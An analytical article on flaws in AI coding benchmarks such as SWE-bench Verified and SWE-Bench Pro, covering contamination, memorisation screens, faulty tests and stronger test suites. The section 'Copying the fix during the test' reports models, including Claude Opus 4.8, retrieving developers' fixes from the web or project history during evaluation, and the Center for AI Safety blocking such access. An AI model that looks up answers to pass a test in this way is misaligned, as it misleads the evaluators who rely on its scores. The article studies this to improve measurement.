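A model cannot have memorised a fix that didn't exist when its training ended. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea in SWE-bench-Live, which started with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects. All the issues date from January 2024 or later, and the Microsoft team planned to add tasks every month.

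Zhang and colleagues use an AI agent to install the old version of each project, because doing this by hand would make monthly updates impractical. The agent reads the project's setup instructions, picks a base container, then installs packages and runs the tests until they pass. It has access only to package versions available on the date of the frozen commit, because newer ones often break old code. The team discards tasks whose results vary between runs.

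OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live under the same settings. Zhang and colleagues say that this raises concerns about overfitting to SWE-bench. Memory may be part of the reason, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways:

- The median gold patch changes 24 lines in Live, compared with about 15 in the original SWE-bench. The same agent solved 48% of the Live tasks with a fix of under five lines in one file, and under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files.
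- The median Live task has 1,865 pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51 in SWE-bench, so a patch has many more chances to fail.
- Nobody vetted the Live tasks by hand, as OpenAI's reviewers did for Verified, so Live probably contains more tasks that reject correct work.

Two further results from Live count against a large role for memorization. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but not the most recent ones. If it had relied on memorized fixes, it should have done better on the older issues, but its pass rate showed no clear trend by quarter. It also solved only 22.96% of the 216 Live tasks from projects that SWE-bench uses, not much more than the 18.89% it solved of tasks from other projects, so familiarity with a project was evidently not enough. These results don't rule out memorization of the original SWE-bench tasks,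 which have been public for longer and which many more people have copied and discussed.

SWE-rebench also collects recent tasks and reports results by month. AI-Radar, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% on 48 tasks from January 2026. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* update lists them at 65.3% and 64.4% on the 57 new tasks in February's results.

The same two models gained more than 13 points in a month. In that time the leaderboard dropped an 80-step limit, which may have helped, and the new tasks may have been easier. Chance matters too, since a score near 50% on 48 tasks has a standard error of about seven points.

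Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8% on Verified, but its score on new tasks was 29 points lower in January and 15.5 points lower in February. The gap nearly halved in four weeks for the same model, so it is not a measure of memorisation. New tasks are still useful for comparing models, as long as all of the models finished training before the tasks appeared. Later models may have the same tasks in their training data.

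### Private tasks and memorisation screens

OpenAI prefers to address contamination with tasks that are never made public. It points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, but admits that this takes a lot of resources. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro until such benchmarks existed for coding. GPT-5's questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

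SWE-bench Pro also includes tasks from private commercial code. According to Morph, a software vendor, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best scores on both sets on 14 September 2026, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones. The ten-point gap can't be attributed to memorization alone, because commercial projects may be harder to work in.

Keeping a benchmark private also means that outsiders have to trust its owner that the tests are sound. Audits such as PatchDiff and UTBoost were possible only because anyone could download the tests and gold patches. Secrecy doesn't stop every kind of copying either. Models have copied some solutions from project history left in the test environment, a problem that the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* covers in an appendix.

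Some developers now check for memorised solutions themselves when they launch a model. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model read each patch and estimate the probability that it came from memory. The Claude model treated exact copies of distinctive comments as evidence, but not similarities that any competent solution would share. If a task was flagged for one model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score.

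At Anthropic's usual threshold, the screen removes 8–15% of the problems in each SWE-bench variant, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrows by at most 3.5 points. Before screening, the two models scored 93.9% and 80.8% on Verified, so at least 9.6 points of the 13.1-point lead would remain. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and adds that the model also improved on internal benchmarks absent from all training data.

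That is decent evidence about the difference between the two models but much weaker evidence about either score, since both models may have seen the same fixes. The screen can also miss a model that remembers what to do and writes it in its own words, as GPT-5.2 could have done with `edit_only`. Anthropic reports that when it puts the flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fall while Mythos Preview's stays about the same, which would make sense if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder flagged tasks.

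Later that month, Anthropic addressed the question for Claude Opus 4.7 in a footnote to the launch announcement. Its screens had flagged some tasks in Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when those tasks were excluded. The footnote does not include the number of flagged tasks or the scores without them.

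## February to July 2026: OpenAI withdraws its support for two benchmarks

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty tasks. Reviewers had audited tasks that its o3 model kept failing and found that more of them were faulty than sound. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in July.

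### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI picked out 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and when one of them reported a fault, another team checked it. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%:

- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were overly strict. OpenAI called these narrow tests at the time.
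- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the prompt was underspecified. OpenAI's name for this fault at the time was wide tests.
- The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had faults that fitted neither group.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited sample. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of trouble, so the sample should contain a much higher share of faulty tasks than Verified as a whole. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. Nobody audited the other 362. Since o3 solved those reliably, their tests accept some patches, but the tests may be too weak or may require something that o3 happened to know.

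The audit also had no comparison group. Reviewers who know that a strong model keeps failing a task may be quicker to blame the test. Including tasks that o3 solved reliably, without telling the reviewers which they were, would have shown how often reviewers found fault with tasks that work.

All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review, including the 49 with overly strict tests. A reviewer who only reads such a test has to imagine a correct solution that differs from the gold patch to see the problem. By 2026 OpenAI had 64 attempts per task from o3 alone, which would have supplied plenty of alternative solutions.

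If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6%. The best reported score in February was 80.9%, so models seemed to have little room left to improve. Later models scored well above that limit. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%, a score it takes from Anthropic.

### A name to guess and two bugs left out

OpenAI published one example of each main fault. The task pylint-4551 concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user reported that Pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. If the code says `a: str = None`, the diagram doesn't show that `a` should hold text. The user wanted to see "something like" `a : String`.

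The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If a patch doesn't define `get_annotation`, Python stops at this line with an import error. None of the tests in the file run, so the patch fails all of them, including any that check behaviour it didn't change. The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`, and a good solution could do the same work in an existing function or one with another name. SWE-bench's 2023 filter for import errors was supposed to catch tasks like this.

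The task sympy-18199 has a different problem. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p:

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p).

According to the issue, the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the issue's example, a is 17 × 17 = 289, n is 5 and p is 17. Both 289 and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, so 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. A short special case would fix this.

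But the pull request behind the task fixed three issues, and the model is given only the one about zero. Among other changes, the developers made the function work when p is not prime, which is a larger job. For example, x² ≡ 4 (mod 15) has four solutions, 2, 7, 8 and 13, and the usual way to find them is to solve the equation for 3 and for 5 separately and then combine the results. The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described to them but failed the tests for the other two.

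### How Scale AI tried to prevent this

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), who built it, wanted harder tasks, less contamination and fewer correct patches rejected. They divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download the tasks |
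| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Private, kept for checks on overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 owned by startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release their source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this discourages AI companies from training on the code. But the code is still on the public web, and OpenAI's contamination probe found some traces of Pro tasks in models.

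The tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The gold patches change an average of 107 lines in 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues excluded very small edits, whereas they count 161 tasks in Verified that need only one or two changed lines. They also aimed for 50 to 100 tasks per project so that no project could dominate the score as Django does in SWE-bench. (The commercial projects average only 15.)

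Larger changes usually add new functions, whose names a model would have to guess, so Scale AI had people write a fuller request in up to three parts. The problem statement reads like an ordinary issue. The requirements list the behaviour that the tests check, including the exact wording of an error message if a test checks for it. The interface, included where a task needs one, gives the names, inputs and file locations of new functions.

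One task is a feature for Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every published book. The site gets book details from Amazon and another source, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback. The problem statement explains why this would help, and the requirements specify a function called `stage_from_google_books` and the file it belongs in. Under the requirements, the site should use Google only for books that have a 13-digit ISBN and weren't found on Amazon, and only if two settings are on. If Google returns more than one book, the code must log a warning and skip the import.

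With requests like this, the Pylint task would have included the name `get_annotation`, and the SymPy task would have had a line about non-prime numbers. So OpenAI had a reasonable basis for its recommendation in February, because Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro to prevent the faults that OpenAI had just found in Verified.

The additions raised scores considerably. In runs with a tight budget, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full request and 8.4% with only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the extra detail is missing. That is surely part of it, but the requirements also make the task easier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A model that reads the requirements doesn't have to work out, for example, what should happen when Google returns two books,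 which it might otherwise have got wrong.

People also read every fail-to-pass test and dropped any that were irrelevant to the request or too broad. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that a correct solution might still fail the remaining tests.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Test conditions account for some of that rise. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort, in runs that Deng and colleagues limited to 50 steps and $2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits and 42.7% in their main results, where the best score was Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43.6%. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own figure for Claude Mythos 5. Measured from 43.6%, the gain is about 37 points rather than 57, which is still very fast.

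A single model's score also depends on who runs the test. The Center for AI Safety used Terminus-2, a scaffold that provides only a command line, and also tested GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table also includes scores from the models' developers and from Scale AI's leaderboard.

| Tester | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% |
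| Center for AI Safety, Codex | 54.7% | – |
| The model's developer | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| Scale AI, mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is six points ahead in the top row and seven points behind in the bottom one. Scale AI's margins of error are about 3.6 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

### The July audit

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways.

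In one review, AI agents based on Codex investigated each task. They could run the project's tests, inspect its code and look at how models had failed. This helped them tell a real gap in the request from one that a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. After several investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision on whether it was broken. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

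In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the request, the tests and the gold patch before they could consult the filter's analysis. They found that 249 tasks (34.1%) were broken.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

| Fault | What is wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They demand an implementation detail that the request never stated | Correct patches fail |
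| Underspecified prompt | The request omits behaviour that the tests check and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
| Misleading prompt | The request points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the request fail |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the request | Incomplete patches pass |

The Pylint task from February fits the top row, and the SymPy task fits the row below it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an Open Library task as an example of a misleading prompt. The request specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the request would fail. Scale AI's longer requests were meant to stop tests from rejecting valid solutions, but each added sentence could also contradict a test.

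The July reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, a fault for which neither Verified's 2024 reviewers nor its 2026 auditors had a separate category. It was the fault the engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agents identified it in 4.1% (about 30).

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
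| Mainly other faults | about 170 | about 180 |

If OpenAI counted the low-coverage tasks as broken, the bottom row shows that the two reviews found similar numbers of tasks that unfairly reject correct patches. Weak tests can account for about 39 of the 49 extra tasks the engineers called broken. However, the reviews may not have picked the same tasks. OpenAI says the engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. It regards the agents' count as conservative and settled on an estimate of about 30%.

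The true number could be higher or lower. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help identify unfair tests but are less useful for finding weak ones, because weak tests let incorrect solutions pass. Low-coverage tests may therefore be more common than either review suggests.

However, the engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious. "Not broken" was never their most common label for a flagged task. Either the filter was very accurate or the reviewers found faults because they expected to. Mixing in a few dozen unflagged tasks would have helped to settle this, as in February.

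The share of broken tasks also differs from the share of wrong results, because a broken task gives a wrong result only when its fault changes whether a particular patch passes. If a test is overly strict, for example, a bad patch still fails, as it should. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a software vendor's commentary, warns buyers of "a known defect rate of nearly one in three", which is correct as a share of tasks.

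SWE-Bench Pro seems to have a higher share of faulty tasks than Verified, at 27–34% compared with at least 16%. The comparison isn't quite fair to Pro, because OpenAI screened all of its public tasks but only 138 of Verified's. Still, Pro's more elaborate requests did not solve the problem. OpenAI attributes it to the source material. Developers write tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the model isn't given, and they have no reason to make those tests accept every other good way of making the change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write purpose-built benchmarks, but it did not name a replacement for SWE-Bench Pro.

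### More passes than sound tasks

Most of the faults that OpenAI found should make models fail, and yet the best score is higher than the number of sound tasks allows. Let b be the share of broken tasks and R the pass rate. A model that passed every sound task would get 1 − b of the total from them, so if R is higher than that, the remainder must come from broken tasks:

passes on broken tasks ≥ R − (1 − b).

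Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% by passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of the passes, or 7.7 percentage points of the score, came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 are sound, so at least 105 passes, or 14.4 points, came from broken tasks.

These are minimums, because they assume a perfect record on the sound tasks. The figures rise quickly if the model missed some of those:

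| Share of sound tasks passed | Passes on broken tasks, if 200 are broken | Passes on broken tasks, if 249 are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 (7.7 points) | 105 (14.4 points) |
| 90% | 109 (14.9 points) | 153 (20.9 points) |

The formula may give no minimum for weaker models. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 58.6%, or 428 passes, all of which could have come from sound tasks.

Low-coverage tests are the simplest explanation for a pass on a broken task, because they accept solutions they should reject. There are too few of them to explain all of Mythos 5's passes on broken tasks. Even if the model passed all 30 low-coverage tasks in the agents' count, at least 26 more passes must have come from tasks with other faults. With the engineers' figures, that number is at least 36. So at least 3.6 points of the score, or 4.9 with the engineers' figures, came from tasks whose main fault should have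 counted against the model.

Some of those passes may be good guesses. The import line in the Pylint test also contains `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the surrounding naming style could well arrive at `get_annotation`, and OpenAI accepted that some models might. Models have improved at this kind of inference, which is a real skill because programmers are supposed to follow a project's conventions. But if a model can regularly work out what a test requires from the surrounding code, perhaps the reviewers should not have called the task broken. The engineers initially judged the task from the request, the tests and the gold patch, which may be why they were stricter than agents that could search the whole project.

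A model may also pass an unfair test because it remembers the fix. In April, Anthropic screened SWE-bench variants for solutions memorised by Mythos Preview and other models, and removed 8–15% of the tasks in each variant. That share roughly matches the minimum of 8 to 14 points, but there is no evidence that the tasks are the same, and Mythos 5 is a later model.

### Copying the fix during the test

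A model may be able to look up a fix instead of remembering it. When a scaffold resets a project to an old commit, later commits can remain in the project's stored history. A model with a command line can search that history for the developers' fix, or download the current version of the project from the web. To prevent this in its own runs, the Center for AI Safety hid the original history, gave the model a new one with a single commit, and blocked the main GitHub addresses. It warned that stronger models might find ways around these measures.

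Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used an AI agent to read the full logs of 731 runs, gmagazine reports. It found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. The model looked the fix up online far more often (57%) than it found it in the project's history (9%). When Cursor blocked both methods, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

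When it scored 87.1%, the model passed about 637 tasks, and it had retrieved the fix in about 400 (63%) of them. Blocking access reduced its passes by only about 103. So it could apparently pass roughly three-quarters of those 400 tasks without retrieving the fix, whether through skill, memory or weak tests.

Copying also can't explain every pass on a broken task. With access blocked, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, or 534 passes, which is 52 more than the number of tasks the engineers counted as sound. By the agents' count the excess is only 3, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on which review was right.

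Cursor reported that the score of the coding model it sells, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points, more than any other model's. Cursor has something to gain from the study, but it is unlikely to have invented a result that makes its own product look bad. Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 is 69.2%, lower than the score Cursor measured even with access blocked, so copying probably did not inflate Anthropic's scores by anywhere near 14 points.

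### Who else found fault with it

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had already published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

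The random sample is an advantage over OpenAI's method, which started from suspicious tasks, but it contains only 30 tasks. If 30% of the benchmark is broken, a random sample of that size could easily contain as few as 4 broken tasks or as many as 14. According to the blog Noqta, there were 789 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, but about 26 runs share each task and its faults, so they provide much less evidence than 789 separate tasks would. The judge was a language model and could be wrong in either direction, and Datacurve had an obvious interest in the outcome.

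The denominators of these percentages are also unclear. If the tests rejected 24% of all correct patches, even a perfect model would score only 76%, yet Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Noqta reads the 8.5% as a share of passing patches, which would make it f in the formula for the true rate. If the 24% is likewise the share of failing patches that are correct, m, a model with a pass rate of 60% has a true rate of 64.5%, and Mythos 5 has a true rate of about 78%. On that reading, SWE-Bench Pro understates the true rate for models with pass rates below about 74% and overstates it for those above.

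Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June, before OpenAI's audit came out. The Decoder reports that the firm removed it because some models had copied the solution from a project's commit history. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the index had used a selection called SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA for about a month. DeepSWE then replaced it and stayed in the index until October.

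The switch changed the order of the leading agents. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. Without the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, its overall score rose from 65 to 76. That put it ahead of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Claude Code with the newer Claude Fable 5 came first with 77.

### OpenAI's stake in the result

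OpenAI competes on these scores, and in June it was well behind on SWE-Bench Pro. R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 80% for Anthropic's two newest models. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that OpenAI withdrew its support in the same week that it released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The audit may still be right. Its finding that tests often reject correct work fits Datacurve's result, and OpenAI reported the same faults in Verified. But OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders have to take both counts on trust. A list of the broken tasks would let anyone check a sample of them and recalculate every model's score on the rest.

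A list of the broken tasks would also show whether Mythos 5 still leads GPT-5.5 on the sound ones. Mythos 5 passed about 159 more tasks overall, so it would lose its lead only if it had also passed at least 159 more of the broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, this could happen only if Mythos 5 passed nearly all of them or GPT-5.5 passed hardly any. That seems unlikely, unless one model had learned or looked up the fixes and the other had not. Mythos 5 therefore probably still leads on the sound tasks, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

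Scale AI does not seem to have responded publicly to the audit. In October 2026, its page for the benchmark did not mention OpenAI's findings. The text still gave the best models' score as about 23%, although the table below it listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5%. Scale AI made the 858 held-out tasks in the same way as the 731 public ones, so they probably have similar faults, but nobody outside the company can check.

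## 2026: stronger tests and what they cost

In 2026, two research groups added tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong patches that the existing tests accepted. Both sets of new tests lowered the leading scores considerably, but it was much harder to show that they rejected only wrong patches.

### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

*SWE-ABS*, published in March 2026 by a team that included UTBoost's lead author, looks for two kinds of weakness in tests. A coverage gap is code affected by the patch that no test runs. A semantic blind spot is code that a test runs without checking enough to detect a wrong result.

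To close coverage gaps, the software gives GPT-5 the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and prompts it to write more tests for unusual cases. Because GPT-5 has seen the gold patch, some of these tests check details specific to that patch. GPT-5 therefore reviews its tests for requirements tied to one implementation, such as exact error messages or a result order that the issue doesn't specify.

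For one Astropy task about a misleading error message, GPT-5 first wrote a test that compared the whole message word for word. The revised test checks only for a few key words and the right column names. But the developers' own test also compares the exact wording, and it stays in the benchmark. SWE-ABS adds tests but doesn't loosen existing ones that are too strict.

The next step is program slicing, which picks out the code that matters to a change. A slice starts from the lines the gold patch changed and extends forward to lines that use a value set there, and backward to lines that set a value used there. If a patch changes how a shop calculates a discount, the slice includes the line that looks up the customer's status and the line that totals the bill, but not the line that prints the date. SWE-ABS stays within the function or class the patch changed, which keeps slices small but can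 miss effects elsewhere in the project. It then finds the lines in the slice that no test has run, and GPT-5 writes tests to reach them.

GPT-5 looks for blind spots in the tests by writing wrong patches that pass them. It makes up to two of these patches per task, called mutants, by altering the gold patch. One task concerns the QDP file format, in which the word "NO" marks a missing value and can be in upper or lower case. The gold patch converts each word to capitals before comparing it. GPT-5's mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests tried only the first two spellings. Three language-model judges vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and behaves differently from the gold patch. The vote matched the researchers' hand labels on 98 of 100 mutants. GPT-5 then writes a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails.

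Occasionally a mutant is correct. If the new tests reject it, they are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them. This safeguard is weak because the prompt specifies wrong patches, so correct ones turn up only by mistake. The paper's example of a correct mutant differs from the gold patch only by a missing comment. The two run identically, so that mutant could not reveal an overly strict test.

### A password that isn't text

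The task django-10973 shows a semantic blind spot. Django can start PostgreSQL's command-line program for a developer, and the task is to pass the database password to it through an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Python accepts only text in an environment variable, so the gold patch converts the password:

```python
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Twenty-five passing patches left out `str()`. They work if the password is text, as it is in the developers' test. If the settings give the password as a number, such as 123456, Python raises an error. The developers' test runs the line that lacks `str()`, so a coverage tool would report no problem.

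SWE-ABS adds a test with a numeric password, and the 25 patches fail it. The failure is real, but the task may not have required handling this case. The request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the requirement comes from the gold patch. A careful programmer would probably add the conversion, though another could reasonably object that passwords are text.

### From 78.8% to 62.2%

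The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems, all of which had passed Verified's original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. *SWE-ABS* counts a task as strengthened if at least one of these patches now fails, and 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%) met that condition.

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
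| GPT-5's first tests, before review | 190 | 10.3 |
| After review, with tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 |
| Also tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 |

Most of the effect came from having a strong model that could see the gold patch write more tests. The review, slicing and coverage steps together added eight tasks, and the wrong patches added 53.

The leading system, Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, took the lead with 65.4%. All 30 systems changed places, but only 42 tasks had separated the first from the thirtieth. The researchers also regraded the 29 entries in the "bash only" setting, where the original scores were more spread out, from 8% to 74.4%, and no entry moved more than three places. The new tests therefore changed the order of systems with similar scores but left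 the broad ranking intact.

Weaker models also benefited from weak tests. In the same setting, 22% of Claude Opus 4.5's previously passing patches failed the new tests, compared with 28% of GPT-4o's.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the method strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%), even though the best system had solved only 45.9% of the benchmark. The researchers drew the 150 from tasks that at least one system had passed. This raises the figure, since a task that no system passes cannot count as strengthened, but harder tasks evidently still don't come with better tests.

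In its July reviews, OpenAI named low-coverage tests as the main fault in only 4% to 9% of Pro's tasks. The gap with SWE-ABS comes mostly from different definitions. SWE-ABS counts a task if one patch from any of 13 systems fails a new test, while OpenAI's reviewers judged whether a task was broken, and looked only at tasks a filter had already flagged.

### Starting from wrong versions of the right answer

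In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for wrong patches that pass the existing tests before writing new tests. They create candidates by altering the gold patch in two ways. A program applies 32 standard small edits, such as swapping "and" for "or" in a condition, and GPT-5-mini writes ten plausible but faulty versions per task.

In 385 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 77%, at least one wrong version passed the original tests. GPT-5-mini produced such a version for 380 of these tasks, and the mechanical edits did so for only 50. The 77% is the share of tasks where a wrong patch could pass, whether or not any system has submitted one. It may be somewhat too high, because a few of the altered versions could still be correct.

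In a sample of 77 of these tasks, the most common reason (56%) was that the tests tried too few inputs. Other tests skipped part of the changed code, checked the result too loosely, or ran only in a clean environment. The password task is in the last group because its test never runs with PGPASSWORD already set, so a version that breaks in that situation passes. SWE-ABS's example shows a different gap in the same short test.

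The clearest example in the paper is django-11276. Django's escape() function converts characters that have a special meaning on web pages into codes, and the task changes the format of those codes. Another function, urlize(), turns web addresses into links and must convert the codes back before reading an address. The gold patch updates both functions. Trae's patch updated only escape(), so urlize() still converted codes in the old format. The patch passed because the developers' test checks only what escape() returns. The new test also checks the link urlize() produces, and Trae's patch fails it.

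GPT-5-mini wrote 1,316 candidate tests. Li and colleagues kept a test only if the gold patch passed it and at least one wrong version failed it. They also rewrote the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, and discarded tests that the rewritten patch failed. This catches tests that depend on names, but not tests that depend on an accidental feature of the gold patch's output, because the rewritten patch's output has the same feature. A language model screened for those.

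The 1,014 surviving tests cover 211 tasks. In those tasks, the original tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines in the code around the gold patch. Adding the new tests raised the average to 51.6%.

The ten leading systems lost between 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points. The new tests rejected 329 of their patches, about 8.5% of those that had passed. Repeating the whole procedure twice gave 353 and 312 rejections, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. Several of the systems also appear in SWE-ABS, whose tests were much harsher:

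| System | Original tests | Tests from Li and colleagues | Tests from *SWE-ABS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

Of the 394 tasks Trae had passed, it fails 32 under one new set of tests and 83 under the other, SWE-ABS. Whether Trae scores higher than live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro also depends on which set is used. The drop may be larger under SWE-ABS because GPT-5 found mistakes that GPT-5-mini missed, or because SWE-ABS rejects more correct patches, and the scores alone can't show which.

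### Why a lower score proves little

Adding tests can lower the score for a fixed set of patches or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A lower score doesn't by itself show that the original was inflated, since a test that failed patches at random would also lower it. Wu and colleagues point out that whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the new tests expect the right results.

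Adding tests can make a pass rate less accurate even if they reject only wrong patches. Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, but 60 of those passes are wrong patches and 60 of its failures are correct ones. These errors cancel out, so the 60% pass rate is correct by luck. If new tests reject all 60 wrong patches and no correct ones, the number of wrong verdicts falls from 120 to 60, but the pass rate drops to 48% even though the model still solved 60% of the tasks.

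Verified has a similar problem, since OpenAI found overly strict tests or underspecified prompts in 75 of its tasks. Trae's 62.2% therefore leaves out some correct work that the original tests had already rejected, and any that the new tests rejected unfairly, so it is not an estimate of how much Trae really solved.

If new tests reject D patches and a share w of those were correct, the number of wrong verdicts changes by

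Dw − D(1 − w) = −D(1 − 2w).

The added tests therefore do more good than harm only if fewer than half of the rejections are unfair. Somebody has to read the rejected patches to find w.

### Checking the rejections

The SWE-ABS researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 Verified tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to the gold patch, despite the automatic review. In pytest-7205, the testing tool pytest crashes when it displays certain raw data. The gold patch displays the data safely and happens to cut it off at 42 characters, instead of the default 240 for the function it uses. One of the new tests required at most 42 characters, so a patch that fixed the crash but kept the default limit would fail.

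The researchers revised or removed such tests before calculating the results above. They call 53 out of 500 (10.6%) a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

The paper also gives results without those 53 tasks: the number of strengthened tasks falls from 251 to 206, the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, and the share of passing patches rejected is 15.2%. By subtraction, the revised tests still strengthened 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 46% of the other 447, and rejected more than twice as many patches per task. The 53 tasks may just be more intricate, or the revision may have missed some unfair requirements.

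Two of the researchers then examined 100 rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to type mismatches, boundary cases and other mistakes. One incomplete fix was meant to make variants of SymPy's permutation class keep their own type, but it changed the main constructor and missed other places that create the objects. The researchers sorted the patches by type of error and had no category for a correct patch, so their results can't be used to estimate w.

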